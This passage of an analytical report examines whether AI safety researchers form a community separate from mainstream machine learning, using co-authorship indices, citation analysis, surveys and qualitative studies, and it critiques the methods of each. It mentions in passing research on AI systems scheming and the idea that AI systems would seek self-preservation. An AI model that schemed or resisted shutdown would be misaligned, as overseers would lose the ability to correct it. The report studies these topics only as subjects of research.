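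The study also assumes that half the authors of every mixed paper work in industry. If the true share were a quarter, industry authors would make up about 20% of the total, and the expected rate for a five-author paper would fall from 81% to 67%. The index would then be about a fifth higher, but still far below one.

### Papers with unknown affiliations

Missing affiliations also lower the index. A paper with unknown affiliations counts towards the expected number of mixed papers but can never count as mixed. To estimate the effect, Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these papers from each year and reassigned the rest in the proportions they found.

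| Year | Papers | Unknown | Mixed, before reassignment | Mixed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 32% | 20.2% | 26.6% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 30% | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 28% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 29% | 19.4% | 25.3% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 37% | 16.6% | 27.6% |

After reassignment, the monthly index rises to between about 0.33 and 0.47, and the apparent decline in collaboration after 2022 disappears. However, the 2025 estimate depends on 15 mixed papers in a sample of 50. Sampling error alone could move that year's share by nearly five percentage points in either direction, so it is unclear from these data whether collaboration rose or fell.

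Missing data can badly distort the index. Maganur and Kejriwal found only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000 from December 2025, which gave an index of 0.006. They sensibly left that month out of their interpretation.

### How common is industry co-authorship?

Other studies report widely different rates of co-authorship between universities and companies. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Färber and Tampakis that found about 3,800 joint papers, compared with 72,000 from universities alone and 1,500 from companies alone. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found 1,919 joint papers among 20,549 at AAAI and IJCAI.

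| Papers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Färber and Tampakis's AI papers | University and company authors | 4.9% |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | University and company authors | 9.3% |
| arXiv AI preprints, 2021–2025 | University and company authors | 19.0%, or 26.3% after reassignment |
| AAAI and IJCAI, 2000–2024 | Any company author | Around 25% |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2020–2024 | Any company author | 11.4% |

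The last two rows come from Li and colleagues, whose "industry collaboration" measure includes papers written entirely by company staff. This partly explains why their figure for AAAI and IJCAI is so much higher than Yamauchi and Katsurai's. The rate for web and information retrieval research was higher still, at 40% to 60%.

The 11.4% for machine learning is hard to believe. Li and colleagues report that the rate fell sharply in 2020–2024 and suggest that this was because companies had built their own research teams and worked less with universities. But a paper from such a team would still have a company author and count towards the rate. International collaboration in machine learning appears to collapse in the same period, as it would if many papers were missing affiliation data.

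The comparison between subfields is unreliable because some errors inflate the rate while others reduce it. Databases often leave out affiliations for conference papers, so Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted them from the papers themselves. In Li and colleagues' list of highly cited papers, the entry for BERT, Google's language model, has no institution. Li and colleagues identified companies by searching affiliations for 171 keywords, including "tech", which would match Georgia Tech and, depending on how the search worked, every institute of technology.

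### Setting these figures beside homophily

These ratios can't be compared directly with the 83.1% homophily that *Mind the Gap!* reports for safety and ethics authors, because the maximum possible propensity depends on a group's size. Language papers make up 41% of SciTraj, so their propensity for citing each other couldn't exceed 2.4 even if they cited nothing else. The maximum for machine learning papers is about 3.5.

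Language processing has the lowest self-citation ratio in the table but is the most closed of the three communities. Multiplying each community's ratio by its share of the corpus gives the percentage of its citations that stay inside the community: 82% for language, 65% for machine learning and 64% for vision. The corresponding Coleman index values are 0.70, 0.51 and 0.48, where 0 is random mixing and 1 is complete closure. The safety–ethics homophily implies an assortativity of 0.66, so established subfields can look about as separate as safety and ethics.

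The subfield figures are at best a rough benchmark for the safety–ethics figure, because they are based on citations and communities defined by venue, while the safety–ethics figure is based on co-authorship and communities defined by keywords.

The NCI differs more from homophily because it counts papers instead of pairs of authors. It counts a paper with nine academics and one company researcher as mixed, although 36 of the paper's 45 author pairs are between academics. Greater separation also means a lower NCI but higher homophily.

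### Sector or community?

Companies and non-profits do much of the research that the safety community considers its own. Some of the distance between safety researchers and academics may therefore be the usual distance between sectors, which also affects people who work on chatbots or image generation. The companies' low centrality in the network of well-known safety papers fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

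A made-up network of 200 authors shows how this could happen. Half are safety researchers and half are mainstream researchers. The groups differ only in that 80 of the safety researchers work in companies, compared with 20 of the mainstream researchers. Each author has ten co-authors, eight in their own sector and two in the other, and chooses them regardless of whether they work on safety.

| Share of ties that lead to universities | Company authors | University authors | All authors |
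|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Mainstream | 20% | 80% | 68% |

By the measure in the last column, safety researchers are less than half as likely as mainstream researchers to work with academics, but the two groups do not differ within each sector. About 61% of all ties join two safety researchers or two mainstream researchers, compared with 50% under random mixing, so the sector gap also makes the communities appear somewhat separate.

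Although 80% of ties here stay within a sector, this produces a homophily of only 61% between communities. Homophily would reach 80% only if every safety researcher worked in a company and every mainstream researcher in a university. Sector differences could therefore explain a moderate gap around safety more easily than an extreme one.

A proper test would compare safety and mainstream researchers in the same sector, with similar team sizes and years. At Google DeepMind, for example, an analyst could check whether safety researchers write with university colleagues less often than other researchers there do, and in universities, whether safety professors have fewer mainstream co-authors than professors in another specialty of similar size. Any remaining differences would support a gap specific to the safety community, while if none remained, sector would be enough to explain the separation.

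Frank reports in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* that industry has overtaken universities as the central hub of AI research, and that social scientists are less likely to cite AI papers by industry authors. Academics might similarly overlook a safety paper because its authors work in industry, or they might overlook it because its subject doesn't interest them. Comparing its citations with those of other papers from the same company would help distinguish these explanations.

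Non-profits make the test harder because the existing studies have no category for them. Yamauchi and Katsurai treat only companies as industry, so a paper by the non-profit Redwood Research and a Berkeley group would ordinarily count as purely academic. Maganur and Kejriwal label some organisations with ".org" addresses as unknown. An analyst would need to group non-profits separately and compare the safety organisations with mainstream ones such as the Allen Institute for AI.

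## What ties between papers and authors can show about culture

Comparing safety and mainstream researchers within the same sector would show whether they work together less than their employers alone would predict, but not what they think of each other. People who say AI safety developed separately from mainstream machine learning usually mean that there is a cultural gap as well. The groups may differ in values, such as how much the risk of catastrophe matters to them. They may also differ in their standards of evidence, so that an argument or experiment convinces one group and not the other, and in whose results they trust without checking.

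A count of ties between papers and authors is evidence about culture only if people who differed culturally would have fewer ties with each other, and many ties would exist despite such differences.

### What a shared paper records

Two people who co-author a paper have usually both judged the work good enough to publish, which suggests some agreement on standards of evidence. Co-authorship is weaker evidence of shared values, because people also write together for practical reasons.

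Supervision can produce co-authorship between people with different beliefs. The demand for advisers pushed some NLP researchers into mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer, which quotes Saphra and Wiegreffe, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If such a professor signs a paper with a student who fears human extinction, the co-authorship network gains a tie between the communities, even if the professor thinks the fear is misplaced.

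Access to computing is another reason to co-author a paper. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, so a university group may take on a company co-author mainly to get access. Colleagues at one company may co-author a paper because they work on the same model. Some people become authors as a courtesy, without contributing much.

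Funding can also connect academics to the safety community without their sharing its views. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who studies that community, described computer science professors who used grants from the FTX Future Fund to take a semester off teaching. The fund, attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, supported causes favoured by effective altruists. She said the professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

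We found no count of how many safety papers have co-authors because of supervision, access or courtesy. Some papers print statements of who did what, which would help identify these cases. It would also help to check whether co-authors kept working together after the student graduated or the company's model became public, since neither would then need the other for practical reasons.

### What a citation records

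Authors cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons, according to *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citation. Researchers distinguish several kinds of citation, including those made for background, for a method, for comparison, or to reject a claim, and perfunctory ones that acknowledge a paper without using it.

Estimates of how often authors use what they cite vary with the method. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) summarizes a study of 350 papers in the *Journal of Informetrics*, whose authors mentioned only 25% of their references more than once. Some of the other 75% are probably perfunctory, but authors may also mention a dataset only once when their whole paper depends on it. The same overview includes a study of 345 citing passages from 40 engineering papers, in which 50% of the citations extended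 the earlier work. Neither figure can be applied to safety papers, since both samples are small and come from other fields.

Researchers can count citations by purpose across a whole field. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) classified 134,127 citations in more than 20,000 NLP papers, separating those essential for understanding a contribution from those that only position a paper among others. But the labels contain errors. Two other attempts to identify the purpose of NLP citations, from 2006 and 2017, were 77% and 70.5% accurate.

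The citation categories also need to suit the question. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) sorts citations into supporting, contrasting and mentioning. "Contrasting" covers both findings that the citing paper disputes and baselines that it improves on. A mainstream paper that beats a safety method on a benchmark would therefore get the same label as one that rejects the safety community's reasoning.

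Classifying citations by whether they use or dispute the cited work, or only mention it, could reverse a trend. If mainstream papers cited safety papers 1,000 times in one year and 2,000 times a few years later, contact would seem to have doubled. But if the share that used or disputed the cited work fell from 40% to 15%, the number of such citations would fall from 400 to 300.

### Four ways ties can grow while attitudes stay the same

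New entrants can change the figures for a whole community. Suppose 100 safety authors each have ten co-authors, two of whom work in mainstream machine learning, so 20% of the group's ties lead outside. If another 100 people join from mainstream labs, and eight of each newcomer's ten co-authors are mainstream researchers, the community's outside share rises to 50%, although none of the original members has a new collaborator. Tracking the original 100 over time would reveal this, because their share would stay at 20%.

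AI safety has plausibly gained many newcomers. Applications to MATS, the fellowship for new safety researchers, grew about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer. The newcomers might also bring the standards of mainstream machine learning, which could change the community's culture without anyone changing their mind. A survey that asked members when they joined could distinguish this from a change in existing members' views.

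If a study labels people by employer and one of two long-standing university co-authors moves to a safety non-profit, their next paper together counts as a tie between the communities. Ties carried over from earlier jobs may be common at METR, since its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier AI companies. Dated career histories would let an analyst separate collaborations that began before a move from those that began after.

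Relabelling adds ties when a topic starts or stops being counted as safety research, as happened with RLHF. An analyst can detect this by applying one definition to every year, then repeating the count with a different one. Readers could also classify abstracts with the fashionable terms blanked out.

The number of joint papers may also rise because a few people who already write with the other community publish more. If ten people in one community each write two papers a year with the other, and never with each other, they produce 20 joint papers a year. If each later writes ten a year, they produce 100, but these still involve only ten people from that community. The analyst should therefore count how many different people have written with the other community, and what share of the joint papers the ten most active wrote.

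### Shared standards without shared papers

Two groups can also read each other's work and agree on what makes a good experiment without writing together, as rival laboratories often do. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference. That reading does not show up in a network unless someone later cites the paper. The many safety and ethics papers classed as disengaged may include work by people who know the other field well.

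The content of papers gives more direct evidence of shared standards. At the ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?*, 93.8% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Of the safety papers, 37.6% analyse the inside of a model and 21.4% design attacks, while about 1% study people and 0.4% audit a system. Safety authors at these conferences seem to favour the same kinds of evidence as machine learning researchers usually do, whoever their co-authors are.

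That conclusion is tentative because the study gives no comparable figure for ordinary machine learning papers. Conference reviewers also choose papers that meet their own standards, so work that safety researchers post only on forums may look different.

In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie checked ten alignment papers for the worst-case evidence he thinks the field needs and for other signs of rigour. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results (95% confidence interval 17% to 69%). Nine discussed their limitations properly. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim, though with only ten papers the true rate could be as high as 28%.

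Many alignment papers seem to lack the worst-case evidence that may set the safety community apart. But Navaie coded the ten papers alone and had no mainstream sample for comparison, and four of the papers were about RLHF, which many mainstream researchers also write about. The lack of replications may also have little to do with culture, since a paper that reports a new result can rarely cite someone else's replication of it. Navaie is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder.

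### A community held together by forums, money and training

The best-known qualitative account of the safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton published in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they began in 2022 by looking at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and at whom the FTX Future Fund supported. Their paper analyses four ways the community recruits people and produces knowledge: online forums and careers advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

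The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discusses AI on forums and takes a job building language models. The student spends their spare time reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed told Overthink that philanthropies, fellowships and boot camps form a network of their own, through which people enter the field and find jobs.

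A citation index does not record shared forums, training programmes or donors, so two people could have all three in common without appearing together in any network of papers. One donor alone, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer.

The forums also control whom members trust. A writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before accepting it, as *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes. Scientific journals have gatekeepers too, but the forums' gatekeepers judge newcomers by the community's own standards.

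Ahmed and her colleagues give stronger evidence of how the AI safety community sustains itself than of how far it differs from machine learning. They chose to study one community in depth rather than compare it with others. Mainstream researchers also have donors, summer schools and prizes, and an equally close study of them might find similar habits. Ahmed's team also started from FTX grants and a careers website, which may have led them to the most committed members.

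The paper did not go through ordinary outside review. Jenna Burrell, who edited the special issue it appeared in, told Hendrix that the issue's authors had reviewed one another's work. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but critics of the safety community object to much the same practice there.

FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and Ahmed asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had dissolved a year later. The community grew instead. This fits their argument that several institutions held it together, but it is only a partial test because the release of ChatGPT also brought in many new members.

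Published responses have mostly used the account without testing it. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, relies on it to explain why existential risk has so much influence on research and policy. No replication of the original research had turned up by October 2026.

Ahmed's own interviews suggest that the culture is not uniform and that even close social ties are uncertain evidence of shared values. She told Overthink that most of the people she spoke to were earnest, but that not all of them identified as effective altruists or cared mainly about the far future. She had met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but said they didn't identify with the label and just liked the community.

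She and her colleagues also began a second study, on the daily work of alignment researchers, which Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, announced alongside the first. In *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), the Science & Justice Research Center announced a talk that would present preliminary findings from the interviews. The talk's title mentions an "epistemic monoculture", but the announcement includes no results. The full study will need to explain how a monoculture can contain such varied motives.

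### Asking researchers what they think

Surveys measure attitudes more directly than co-authorship and citation data do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of them. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists.

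| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

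The groups disagree about the risk, but all of them tend to reject the claim that safety work wastes time. The academics who answered were therefore less worried than the safety researchers but not hostile to their work, and a co-authorship network could not show that combination of attitudes.

Field's sample is very small. He emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied. Each of the nine averages for safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, rounded (1.57 is 11/7), so the averages almost certainly describe seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. The gap on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is still wide, since three of the seven would have had to move from one end of the scale to the other to close it.

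Field also asked how familiar respondents were with terms from AI safety and mainstream machine learning. Among academics, 30% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The figure was 63% for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, and 70% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different goals would seek similar means, such as self-preservation. These figures suggest a gap in reading, but some of the unfamiliarity is just specialisation, since 44% knew equally little about Markov random fields, a statistical tool from mainstream machine learning.

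According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts the survey's table, which implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

Larger surveys suggest that the two communities share some concerns. Field cites a survey of thousands of NeurIPS authors by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. About 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Many of them have probably never written a paper with anyone in the safety community. Field also describes Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with around 100 AI experts, which suggest a difference in standards. Machine learning researchers preferred arguments about risk that were technical and written for them over philosophical ones.

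Other studies cover only one side. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 63.9% of LessWrong members favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, but gives no matching figure for machine learning researchers. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024 what big mistakes their community had made, and told them to give their own views instead of deferring to others', a sensible precaution in a close community. But the questions changed as the interviews went on, which makes the answers hard to compare.

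None of these surveys measured how far each group trusts the other's results.

### From contact to culture

A network result on its own can support a claim about contact, for example that safety authors write with mainstream colleagues less often than chance would predict. A claim about culture needs a second source of evidence. For example, Transformer quotes a recent critique of research on scheming by AI systems. Its authors observe that a "small set of overlapping authors" in a close community wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and warn of groupthink. A co-authorship network could confirm the overlap. To find out whether the overlap produced groupthink, outsiders could read the same model outputs without knowing the published interpretation, and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

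Researchers could test trust in a similar way. They could show the authors in a network the same abstract, labelled at random as coming from a university or a safety non-profit, and ask how much they believe the result. If people with few collaborators in the other community were more sceptical of its work, that would link contact to trust. It wouldn't show which came first, because people tend to write with colleagues they already trust. Repeating the experiment with the same people a few years later, after some had gained co-authors in the other community, would help to settle that.
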